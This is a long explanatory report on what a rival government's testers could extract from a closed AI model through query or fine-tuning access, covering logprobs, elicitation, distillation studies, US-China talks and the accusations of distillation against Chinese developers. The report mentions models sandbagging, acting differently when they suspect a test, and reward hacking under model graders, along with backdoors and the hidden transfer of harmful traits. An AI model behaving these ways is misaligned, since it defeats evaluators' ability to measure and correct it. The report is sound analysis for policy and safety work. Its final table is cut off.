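# What a rival government's testers could extract from an AI model through query and fine-tuning access

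## What access would a rival government's testers be given?

Several governments now test AI models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking into computer networks or planning a biological attack, preferably before the models are released. To test a closed model, whose weights stay on the developer's own servers, they depend on the access the company grants. Allies already share this work. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) cites the American and British AI safety institutes' joint testing of OpenAI's model o1 in 2024. Joint testing between rivals raises a further worry, because testers who can question a model for weeks may learn more from it than how dangerous it is.

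Suppose a Chinese government laboratory receives an account on an American company's unreleased model. For two weeks, its experts send the model prompts and read the replies. They want to know whether the model can find an unknown flaw in the software that runs a hospital's network and write a program to exploit it. The model runs on the company's machines, and the experts never hold a copy of it. Here the experts are the tester, and the company is the host developer. What the tester could extract depends on the account's settings.

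### What the model computes and what the user sees

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that training has set and that determine how it responds. Anyone with the file of weights and enough hardware can run the model. To produce a reply, the model takes the text so far and computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which typically holds tens of thousands of tokens or more. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. If zᵢ is the logit of token i, its probability is

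pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The service draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the computation for the next one.

A logprob is the natural logarithm of one of these probabilities, or zᵢ − ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). If a vocabulary had only three tokens, "yes", "no" and "unsure", with logits of 4, 2 and 1, their probabilities would be about 84%, 11% and 4%, and their logprobs −0.17, −2.17 and −3.17. The gap between "yes" and "no" is 2 in both the logits and the logprobs. A full set of logprobs therefore reveals the logits except for a constant added to all of them. A user who receives only text sees the word "yes" but none of these numbers.

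Many recent models also write out intermediate steps before the final answer. This reasoning trace consists of ordinary tokens, and the developer decides whether users see all of it, a summary or nothing.

### From text to fine-tuning

The most limited useful access returns only text, which is enough for much of an evaluation. The tester can give the model several hundred pieces of faulty software and count the flaws it finds, connect it to tools and let it work through a simulated network, or try to talk it out of its refusals. Rare behaviour is harder to detect this way. If the model writes a working attack once in 10,000 tries, the tester has to run the prompt about 30,000 times for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

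Logprobs can shorten that search. If the service scores text that testers supply, they can write out an attack and add up the logprobs of its tokens to find how likely the model was to produce that exact text. Other working attacks would have to be scored separately. Logprobs also show how sure the model is of an answer, and whether a model that still gets a problem wrong has come closer to the right solution than its predecessor did. However, a service may return logprobs for only the few most likely tokens at each step, which hides rare behaviour first.

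If reasoning traces are visible, the tester can look at how the model reached its answer. The model may have analysed the hospital's code or recognised an already published flaw, and only the analysis would suggest a danger to software that nobody has examined yet. A trace may also include a remark that the task looks like a test. Good behaviour after such a remark is weak evidence of how the model would behave in ordinary use. Because the trace is not a complete record of the computation, the model may suspect a test even if the trace does not mention it.

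A tester with ordinary customer access who asks for help attacking a hospital will probably get a refusal, which doesn't show whether the model is capable of helping. Testers therefore ask for access with the safeguards off, which usually means removing two layers. The developer can turn off classifiers, the separate programs that screen prompts and replies, for a single account. Refusals trained into the model itself are harder to remove because that requires a different version of the model. With both layers gone, the tester can estimate what a criminal who bypassed them could get. Testers call the effort to bring out the most a model can do "elicitation", and a test with the safeguards on will tend to understate what the model can do.

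With fine-tuning access, the tester uploads its own examples, such as worked solutions to intrusion exercises, and the host developer's service trains a private copy of the model on them. The tester can query that copy but never receives its weights. A short round of training can bring out a skill that no prompt had brought out. It may also expose a model that has been underperforming on purpose, since training on correct answers rewards the model for showing what it can do. If paying customers will be able to fine-tune the model after release, the tester also has reason to check whether the safeguards survive fine-tuning.

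The host developer can grant these kinds of access in any order. For example, it could switch off the classifiers for a visiting team but still withhold logprobs and reasoning traces.

### What could leave with the team

Much of the access that improves the test also lets the testers extract more. They could train their own model on the tested model's answers, a technique known as distillation, to reproduce some of its abilities. They could also try to work out how the host developer built the model. The usual example is finding the hidden dimension, which is the length of the internal vector from which the model computes its logits and a measure of the model's width. Well-chosen queries might also recover some of the model's weights (also called parameters). Host developers often keep training data confidential, but models can reproduce passages they have memorised, and testers who question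 a model persistently may find out whether it was trained on a particular book or database.

Stealing the weights is different from all of these because the thief gets the entire model. They can run it without limit, train away its refusals and fine-tune it at will, and account settings can no longer restrict them. Someone who leaves with only saved answers has a sample of the model's behaviour, which could be valuable, but they still need a base model, computing power and time to build anything from it.

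Testing can also expose the tester's secrets to the host developer. The tester's prompts arrive on the developer's servers, and a good test of hacking skill may draw on information the tester's government would rather not disclose. Bucknall and colleagues note that evaluating cyber-offensive abilities may require sharing sensitive information, and they cite early prototypes of test environments that keep the questions private. A rival might therefore turn down an account even if the host developer were willing to offer one.

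### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Neither government has publicly agreed to anything like the two-week account. Official talks on AI between the two countries are recent. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the two governments held a dedicated dialogue in Geneva in May 2024, and that November their presidents agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that at a summit in Beijing in May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a protocol for best practices to keep non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models.

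The next summit, in Washington in September 2026, produced official wording. The American version is in a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the relevant lines are reprinted in the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The two countries set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred name for AI, "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI". They scheduled the next exchange for no later than November and agreed to create a communication channel for incidents. The Chinese State Council's text, which ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints beside the American one, is almost the same but keeps the word AI. Neither passage mentions the testing of models. Trump had written before the summit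 that the subject would be a big topic but that "I want to leave it exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said that the United States expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In such an exchange, officials tell one another how they test, such as how many attempts to allow a model at a hacking task or how to grade its answers, but neither side would have to give the other access to its models.

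Analysts who spoke to VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, had modest expectations for the November meeting. They thought the two sides might set up a way to notify each other of incidents, but did not expect them to discuss technological cooperation. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said September's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

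Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer communication to guard against AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to a report by the state news agency Xinhua in Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Both sides promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, The Straits Times reported in *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Bessent described the most specific result the next day, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. None of the written statements from the meeting include that understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Nine days after the meeting, neither government had explained how it would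 work, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

No result on testing methods appears to have become public from these talks, and the public record of them contains no case in which one side gave the other's testers access to a closed model. The o1 exercise shows that a foreign government's experts can work on a company's unreleased model, but because the governments involved were allies, it does not show that a company would accept experts from a rival government.

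It is not obvious who the testers would be. Many US agencies have some role, but none is clearly responsible for model evaluation, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The Asia Society describes a similar problem among Chinese ministries. In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 began a classified evaluation process focused on cyber abilities, but companies take part voluntarily.

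American policy has meanwhile been moving towards giving China less remote access. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its limits on advanced AI chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese entities rent computing power (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). A White House memorandum, described in an analysis from Fudan University, also accuses actors based mainly in China of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The administration would therefore need a strong reason to ask an American company to open an account for a Chinese state laboratory.

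### Open weights make the bargain lopsided

American officials also have less to gain from a trade of accounts. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the weights and anyone may download and run them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body for AI, has evaluated models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and Kimi models from Moonshot AI, another Chinese company. CAISI doesn't need the developer's permission to test a model with published weights.

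A tester with a downloaded copy of the model chooses its own level of access. It can read every logit and every full reasoning trace, and it faces no classifiers unless it installs them. It can fine-tune for as long as its budget lasts. It can also inspect the calculations inside the model, which an ordinary account does not allow. Because the model runs on the tester's own machines, the developer never sees the questions. The architecture and parameters are already public, so the only secrets left to probe for are how the developer trained the model and on what data.

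A Chinese laboratory can do all this with the open-weight models that American companies publish, but not with their strongest models, which are closed. If the two governments traded accounts one for one, the American side would expose closed models and mostly receive access to models it can already examine. To make the trade even, China would have to offer something a download does not provide, such as access before release or access to models that a Chinese company serves only from its own machines. The imbalance would shrink if Chinese developers stopped publishing the weights of their best models, because American testers would then have to ask for access too.

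### Why evaluations are hard to share

Bucknall and colleagues address which kinds of technical safety work rivals can do together, a broader question that includes whether a trade of access could be safe at all. They argue from historical cases and the nature of each kind of work, without experiments, so their ranking is an informed judgement.

They name four risks. Joint work on safety could advance AI capabilities everywhere, including harmful ones. It could help the rival more than it helps the leading country, either through the results or through the knowledge and resources the partners share along the way. It could expose secrets about other strategic technologies. For example, an honest study of how AI might attack a country's digital infrastructure requires detailed knowledge of that infrastructure. It could also let an ill-intentioned partner do damage, for instance by planting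 a backdoor (a hidden way in) in a system both sides use.

They weigh four areas of work against these risks and find verification research and the writing of shared protocols less challenging than shared infrastructure or evaluations. By verification, they mean checking a claim about a system. Asking what data a developer trained a model on is an assessment, while verification takes a model and a dataset and confirms or refutes that the developer used the dataset to train the model. Verification can limit what the inspector learns to whether a claim already known to both parties is true. They compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let others fly over their territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Writing protocols carries little risk because it records what the parties already know and involves no direct contact with anyone's model.

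Evaluations are harder to share safely because elicitation techniques, which bring out a model's best performance in a test, can also improve the model in use. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of the instruction to "think step by step", which began as a line in a prompt and raised scores on many tasks. Joint testing may also require privileged access to the models and the systems around them, which a partner could use to compromise either. Bucknall and colleagues still see limited risk in rivals building benchmarks together, and they suggest subjects such as a model's tendency to produce false or biased content, where neither side has to reveal much.

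In this scheme, Bessent's exchange of best practices would be close to the protocols if officials discussed only procedure, but more sensitive if they shared elicitation techniques. The two-week account belongs with the joint exercises that need privileged access.

The paper does not mention distillation in its discussion of evaluations. Its general account of how a rival might gain an advantage is broad enough to include distillation, since it covers side benefits of access. But when the paper applies that risk to evaluations, it discusses elicitation techniques and dangerous-capability tests that could guide a rival's own development. Testers who saved the model's answers to their own questions would have training data without needing either.

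## How does training on a model's answers transfer its abilities?

Testers who left with a model's saved answers could use them for distillation, which means training their own model (the student) on the answers of the other (the teacher). The student is usually a base model, which has already learned to predict text by training on trillions of words and needs examples of how to apply that ability.

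Suppose a laboratory wants to make a student model better at contest mathematics. It gathers problems from old contests, textbooks and online forums, or has a model write new ones. It sends every problem to the teacher model and saves the reply, and it may ask several times per problem to get different solutions. It then removes duplicates, garbled replies and, where it knows the correct answers, solutions that end in a wrong one. Careful laboratories also remove problems that resemble those in the benchmarks they will use later, because training on them would inflate the student's scores. Finally, the laboratory trains the student on the remaining problems and replies, adjusting the student's weights to make the teacher's reply to each problem more probable, token by token.

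### Copying probabilities and copying text

The technique got its name from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They wanted to shrink a large network, or an average of several, into one that is cheap to run. Because they owned the teacher, they could read all its logits and train the student on complete probabilities. If vᵢ is the teacher's logit for option i and zᵢ the student's, the two sets of probabilities are

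pᵢ = exp(vᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ/T)  and  qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature. At T = 1 this is the ordinary formula, and a higher T flattens the probabilities so that small ones count for more. Training then looks for the student weights that make the following loss as small as possible:

L = −T² Σᵢ pᵢ ln qᵢ − λ ln q_c

The first term is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. When Hinton and colleagues know the correct answer c, they add the second term, which they compute at T = 1 and give a small weight λ. The factor T² keeps the two terms in balance, because the first term's gradients would otherwise shrink as the temperature rises.

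A user who receives only text has no pᵢ to match. The loss becomes

L = −Σₜ ln q(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where x is the prompt and yₜ is the t-th token of the teacher's reply. If the service draws tokens at T = 1, this loss pulls the student towards the same target as full probabilities would, averaged over enough replies. It just takes many more replies to get there.

The three-token vocabulary from the previous section shows why. The teacher gives "yes" 84%, "no" 11% and "unsure" 4%, while the student starts at 33% for each. Training on the full probabilities at T = 1 pushes each logit by the teacher's probability minus the student's, so "yes" goes up by 0.51, "no" goes down by 0.22 and "unsure" goes down by 0.29. A single example therefore ranks "no" above "unsure". If the student sees only the word "yes", that token's logit goes up by 0.67 and the other two go down by 0.33 each, so the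 example doesn't rank them. Someone with text alone would need about 24 queries, on average, to see "unsure" once, and about 1,500 to measure its probability to within a percentage point. At T = 2 the teacher's probabilities become 63%, 23% and 14%, which gives the unlikely tokens more influence.

Hinton and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller, more simply trained one made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's probabilities at a temperature of 20, it made 74. They then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. It still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test after they raised its bias for that digit to the value that worked best. It could do this because the large network's probabilities for images of other digits carried information about which of them looked like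 a 3.

Outsiders seldom get complete output probabilities from a closed model, and they can train a student to match them directly only if both models divide text into the same tokens. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) reports that earlier work on transferring reasoning mostly aligned the two models' output probabilities or internal features, while researchers now commonly fine-tune the student on text written by a reasoning model.

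### The imitators of 2023

Training on text alone gave disappointing results at first. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained open models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters to imitate ChatGPT, using between 300,000 and 150 million tokens of imitation data. For broad imitation, they collected ChatGPT conversations and answers that were already public. About 70 crowd workers then compared answers to 255 prompts without knowing which model had written them, and rated roughly 70% of the imitators' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better.

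Benchmark results were very different. On Natural Questions, which asks for facts found in Wikipedia, the 13-billion-parameter base model scored 20 and ChatGPT scored 31. Training on the public conversations lowered the base model's score to 15. The resulting imitator had picked up ChatGPT's style instead. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model also used one 13% of the time, and the most heavily trained imitator did so 81% of the time. A second ChatGPT answer was also a list 83% of the time. The imitators also took on ChatGPT's confident tone, so crowd workers without expert knowledge could easily miss the models' errors.

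Imitating ChatGPT on a narrow task worked much better. Gudibande and colleagues gave ChatGPT examples from a set of ten question-and-answer pairs and had it write 6,000 similar ones. Training on these raised the same base model's score from 20 to 27, compared with ChatGPT's 31. They concluded that a modest amount of fine-tuning mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has, and that a better base model improves broad ability more than additional imitation data does.

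Models trained to imitate ChatGPT also learned its caution, and their output became less toxic as they trained on more of its answers. A model trained on answers given with the safeguards off would not learn that caution from them.

### Why a reasoning trace is worth more than an answer

The 2023 imitators learned from finished replies, but a reasoning model's trace gives a student far more to copy. In the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong secondary-school students, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A student model that sees only "204" has to find the method by itself, while a trace supplies the method, including the false starts and the checks that caught them. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the developer's paper on the Chinese reasoning model of that name, reports that the model wrote an average of 8,793 tokens per problem on a set of contest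 problems from 2024. Each of those tokens adds a term to the text loss when a student is trained on the trace.

Even traces that end in a wrong answer seem to help. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) got large gains from a training set in which their grader judged only 53.6% of the solutions correct. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) tried many ways of verifying and filtering answers, but none brought a significant improvement. This is indirect evidence for the value of traces, since the experiments included no students trained without them for comparison.

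If the developer hides the model's reasoning trace, an outsider can still ask the model to write out the steps behind a finished answer. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) alleges that DeepSeek did this with Anthropic's model, Claude. The result is still a worked explanation, though it may differ from the steps the model actually took.

### DeepSeek-R1 and its students

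DeepSeek published a direct comparison between learning from a teacher model and learning without one. It fine-tuned six open-weight Qwen and Llama models, made by Alibaba and Meta, on about 800,000 samples generated with its R1 model. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) gives the split as roughly 600,000 reasoning samples and 200,000 samples of writing and other general tasks.

The alternative was reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and training makes its successful attempts more likely. DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5-32B, a base model with 32 billion parameters, this way for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, code and science. The table compares the resulting model with three of the distilled students and the teacher. GPQA Diamond contains PhD-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench contains programming problems. All scores are percentages.

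| Model | Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | R1's samples | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | R1's samples | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | R1's samples | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | Reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | The teacher | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The distilled 32-billion-parameter model beat its counterpart by about 26 points on AIME and came within about 7 points of R1. The comparison excludes the cost of the teacher, which DeepSeek built with reinforcement learning on a much larger base model. Distillation is attractive to an outsider because the developer has already paid that cost. However, DeepSeek had unlimited use of its own model, which a visiting tester would not have.

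### A thousand examples or a million?

A student model may need very little data. Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a Qwen model already trained to follow instructions, on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces and answers from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The training took 26 minutes on 16 high-end Nvidia chips and raised the number of 2024 AIME problems the student solved from 8 to 15 out of 30. When the researchers added the word "Wait" to keep it from ending its reasoning too early, it solved 17, compared with Gemini's 18.

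Muennighoff and colleagues chose the 1,000 examples from a pool of 59,029 questions, all of which they first had Gemini answer. They dropped the questions that either of two smaller Qwen models could solve, then sampled across 50 subject areas, favouring problems with long traces. Training on 1,000 random examples from the cleaned pool gave 36.7% on AIME, against 50.0% for the selected set. Although the student trained on only 1,000 answers, selecting them this way took about 59,000 queries. A team could save many of those queries by judging difficulty without the teacher, but selecting by trace length would still require the traces.

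Training on the full pool gave 53.3%, and Muennighoff and colleagues concluded that the extra data added little. That conclusion is weak because the test had only 30 problems. Their 95% interval for the difference runs from 13 points worse to 20 points better, so the extra data could have helped a lot.

Larger studies did find gains from more training data. In *NaturalThoughts* (2025), students based on Qwen and Llama models with 7 and 8 billion parameters kept improving as their training sets grew from 1,000 to 10,000 examples, even when the examples were chosen at random. Performance across a broader set of tasks had not levelled off at 500,000 examples.

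Guha and colleagues ran more than 1,000 experiments to find out which choices matter in building a training set, generating 31,600 examples per strategy and training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on each set. Collecting many answers to the same question was an effective way to enlarge a dataset by a factor of 16 or more. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1 although it scored lower on the benchmarks. A laboratory may therefore gain less than it expects from switching to a higher-scoring teacher.

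OpenThinker3-7B, the project's final student model, trained on 1.2 million examples from QwQ-32B and scored 69.0% on AIME 2024. Earlier versions scored 14.3% with about 17,000 examples, 29.3% with 114,000 and 60.7% with about a million. The question sources and the teacher also changed between versions, so the number of examples accounts for only part of the improvement.

Guha and colleagues report that OpenThinker3-7B averages 55.3 over 12 tasks, against 42.9 for DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size. Some of that lead may come from how they ran the tests. They measured DeepSeek's model at 33.2% on GPQA Diamond, where DeepSeek reports 49.1%. OpenThinker3-7B scored 53.7%, which is more than 20 points above their measurement of DeepSeek's model but less than 5 points above DeepSeek's own figure.

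Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that their base model had already been trained on large amounts of reasoning, and that the 1,000 examples only activated the ability. That would reconcile their result with the larger studies. A small, well-chosen set can bring out a strong base model's existing ability in contest mathematics, while weaker student models and broader subjects need much more data.

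### The teacher as grader and task writer

A teacher can also help a student without solving anything for it. In the version of reinforcement learning that DeepSeek used for R1, the model writes a group of attempts at each problem, and a grader gives attempt i the reward rᵢ. The training signal for that attempt is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

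DeepSeek used groups of 16 attempts. If 4 attempts succeed and get a reward of 1, and 12 fail and get 0, each success gets a signal of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. A problem so easy or so hard for the student that every attempt gets the same reward contributes nothing.

A simple program can grade mathematics by comparing the final answer with the known one. Grading essays or security analyses requires judging quality, which a strong model can do. DeepSeek had its earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, compare pairs of replies, then trained a separate reward model on those judgements. The final dataset held 264,000 judgements, four for each of 66,000 pairs. A rival could use a closed model in the same way, collecting scores instead of solutions. It could also have the model write new tasks and programs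 to check the results. Anthropic alleges that Chinese developers used Claude both to grade answers and to generate tasks.

Grading by a model is less reliable than checking against a known answer. A student model can learn to raise its grades without improving, which researchers call reward hacking. DeepSeek found that longer use of preference rewards could lead to reward hacking, so it used them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final stage of training.

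### What holds a student back

Training on the same 800,000 samples brought the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to 28.9% on AIME and the 32-billion-parameter one to 72.6%. A base model's strength depends on more than size, since the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 55.5% and an 8-billion-parameter Llama student scored 50.4%. Reinforcement learning also needs a good base model. DeepSeek's early attempts with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters brought no meaningful gains on AIME, and the method began to work when DeepSeek moved to larger models.

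The choice of prompts also limits what a student model learns. In the 2023 experiments, training on 6,000 factual questions improved factual accuracy more than training on a far larger collection of general conversations. Answers to a hacking test would teach a student about hacking but probably change its abilities in medicine or law very little. The result with the unseen 3s suggests that this limit loosens when full probabilities are available, although a digit classifier is very different from a language model.

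Long agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps, are harder to copy than single replies. Records of the teacher's work mostly cover situations that the teacher's own actions led to. When the student makes a mistake that the teacher didn't, it faces a situation that its training never covered, and further mistakes become more likely. Small errors add up even without that effect. A student that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without an error in about 37% of attempts. At 99.9% accuracy per step, that rises to about 90% of attempts.

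None of the language-model experiments described so far measured how well agentic skills transfer, because their benchmarks ask for a single reply. Anthropic says the campaigns against Claude focused on agentic coding and tool use. That would suggest the accused companies expected records of such work to be valuable, but it does not show how much of the skill transferred.

### Hidden traits and shared starting points

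A student model can pick up traits from its teacher that have no visible connection to the content of the teacher's answers. In *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature* in April 2026), a model prompted to love owls wrote sequences of numbers. A student trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too, although the data never mentioned them. Broadly harmful behaviour could pass to a student in the same way.

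The transfer worked only when both models had the same base, as with a GPT-4.1 teacher and a GPT-4.1 student. A simplified calculation shows why the starting point matters. Let both models begin with the same weights, and let extra training move the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. On any set of prompts, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ, where J is the matrix of how strongly each output depends on each weight. One small training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. The overlap between the two movements is

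Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

so the student never moves against the teacher's change, whatever the prompts are about. A student with other starting weights has a different J, and the guarantee is gone. Cloud and colleagues saw the same dependence in a small digit classifier. It learned to recognise more than half of the test digits from nothing but random noise and some extra teacher outputs that stood for no digit, and only if it had started from the teacher's initial weights.

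Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to LoRA, a popular fine-tuning shortcut that freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. In one test, a Qwen model named the wolf as its favourite animal in 8.9% of answers before training and 50.4% after training on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves. The share fell to 12.9% when the researchers left out the system prompt (the standing instruction at the top of a conversation) that the student had seen in training. When they trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, the effect disappeared. By contrast, *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students often pick up traits related to the teacher's, which tests for the original trait alone would miss. The traits in the original study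 were also simple, as Nature Asia's summary notes.

A rival with only query access would normally train its student from a different base model. Without the shared starting point, the student would have to learn from the content of the answers. The tester could train a student with the same starting point through the host developer's fine-tuning service, but that student would stay on the developer's servers.

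### Following or overtaking

Researchers and companies disagree about how far distillation can take a competitor. Gudibande and colleagues argued that imitators are "roughly upper-bounded" by the model they imitate. Both loss functions are consistent with this limit, since they reward the student for matching the teacher, including its mistakes. So are the scores. Muennighoff's student solved 17 AIME problems to its teacher's 18, and all of R1's students scored below R1. A competitor also can't copy a model until it exists, so the developer may be well into the next one by the time the copy is ready. DeepSeek's researchers called distillation economical and effective, but wrote that advancing the frontier may still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

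A rival might overtake the teacher model by applying reinforcement learning after distillation, because this training rewards correct answers whether or not the teacher would have found them. DeepSeek did not apply it to its distilled students but expected that it could improve them substantially. In a later comparison by Guha and colleagues, two models that other groups made by applying reinforcement learning to DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student averaged 52.9 and 51.6 over 12 tasks, up from the student's 42.9. On AIME 2024 they scored 71.0% and 68.3%, still below the 79.8% that DeepSeek reports for the teacher, R1, though R1 is a vastly larger model.

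A rival could also combine several teacher models. If its own model no longer improves by training on a teacher's solutions, the rival could use that teacher's grades instead, because judging an answer can be easier than producing it. Gudibande and colleagues acknowledged that using the target model for reinforcement learning might improve on the plain imitation they had tested.

Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the matter, argues that distillation lets competitors acquire powerful capabilities in a fraction of the time and cost of independent development. It also says that extraction at scale requires advanced chips, so by its account saved answers alone would not be enough.

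How much a rival gains from a model's answers depends on what it lacks. A laboratory with a weak base model or few chips would improve only as far as those resources allowed. One with a strong base model and enough chips, but too few good examples and reliable graders, could use the answers to get started and then continue with its own training. DeepSeek appears to have been in that stronger position by early 2025. Reinforcement learning alone raised the AIME score of R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, from 15.6% to 77.9%, without any earlier fine-tuning on worked solutions. The base model could still have learned from other models' reasoning on the web, so DeepSeek also cites a test on a smaller Qwen model released before OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model. That model scored 22.3% after reinforcement learning, while the version Alibaba had tuned to follow instructions scored 7.9%. A developer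 that can train this way without another model's answers has less need of them, but it is also better able to improve on them.

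## What do the accusations against Chinese developers establish?

American companies and government agencies say that Chinese developers have already distilled closed models on a large scale through ordinary customer accounts. A full accusation contains three claims, each needing its own evidence: the developer queried a closed model, it trained its own model on the answers, and the training improved that model. The company that runs the closed model has logs of the queries, but the accused developer has the records of its training data. Measuring the improvement would require training the same model with and without the answers and comparing the results. Researchers have done this with small student models, but outsiders can't do it with a Chinese company's main model.

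### OpenAI's case against DeepSeek

Shortly after R1's release in January 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft claimed that DeepSeek had trained it partly on ChatGPT, according to *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from FDD, a Washington research institute. In 2024, Microsoft's security researchers had noticed people they believed to be affiliated with DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's programming interface, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models.

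Large data transfers are evidence of queries, but they don't show what DeepSeek did with the data. OpenAI hid its o1 model's reasoning traces from users, but Nolan (2025) thought the model's step-by-step answers might have been enough to help train a rival. Nolan also noted that OpenAI would struggle to prove exactly what DeepSeek had done without access to DeepSeek's internal data.

On 12 February 2026, OpenAI told the US House Select Committee on China in a letter that it had observed accounts associated with DeepSeek employees, according to The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*. OpenAI said the employees had bypassed its access restrictions through outside routing services that hid where requests came from, and had written code to collect outputs automatically. These claims were more specific than those of 2025 because they tied the activity to DeepSeek's staff,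 but the evidence was still mainly about access. OpenAI inferred the purpose, which Taipei Times (2026) reports as training the next generation of R1.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) came out on the same day. TechInformed's *Google disrupts Gemini model extraction attempts* reported that one cluster of more than 100,000 prompts was meant to make Google's Gemini model reveal its reasoning. Google said it had disrupted the activity, so the number of prompts doesn't show how many usable traces anyone obtained. In testimony to the Senate, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) attributed the activity that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had detected to Chinese firms.

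### What Anthropic counted

Anthropic gave much more detail on 23 February 2026. It attributed over 16 million exchanges with Claude, sent through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese developers: over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the developers used proxy services, which run large networks of accounts and pass on their customers' requests.

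Anthropic linked the accounts to the companies through IP addresses, request metadata and the infrastructure behind the requests. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their services. The metadata led to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. MiniMax's activity matched its published product plans, and when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

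If Anthropic describes its records accurately, they are strong evidence of who sent the queries. Outsiders can't check the description, because Anthropic published totals and summaries but no logs, and the one prompt it printed only approximates the real ones. Anthropic inferred the purpose of the queries from their pattern. Coordinated accounts sent huge numbers of similar prompts, all aimed at a few valuable skills.

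In a letter dated 10 June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest known campaign against it. Anthropic alleged that operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. That is about 640,000 a day. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

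In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) extended the accusations to seven companies. The table shows its figures alongside those from February.

| Company | February count | September count | What the company did with the answers, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million, May to July | Helped train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 on reasoning transcripts |
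| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July | Saved some exchanges and extracted reasoning from them for training |
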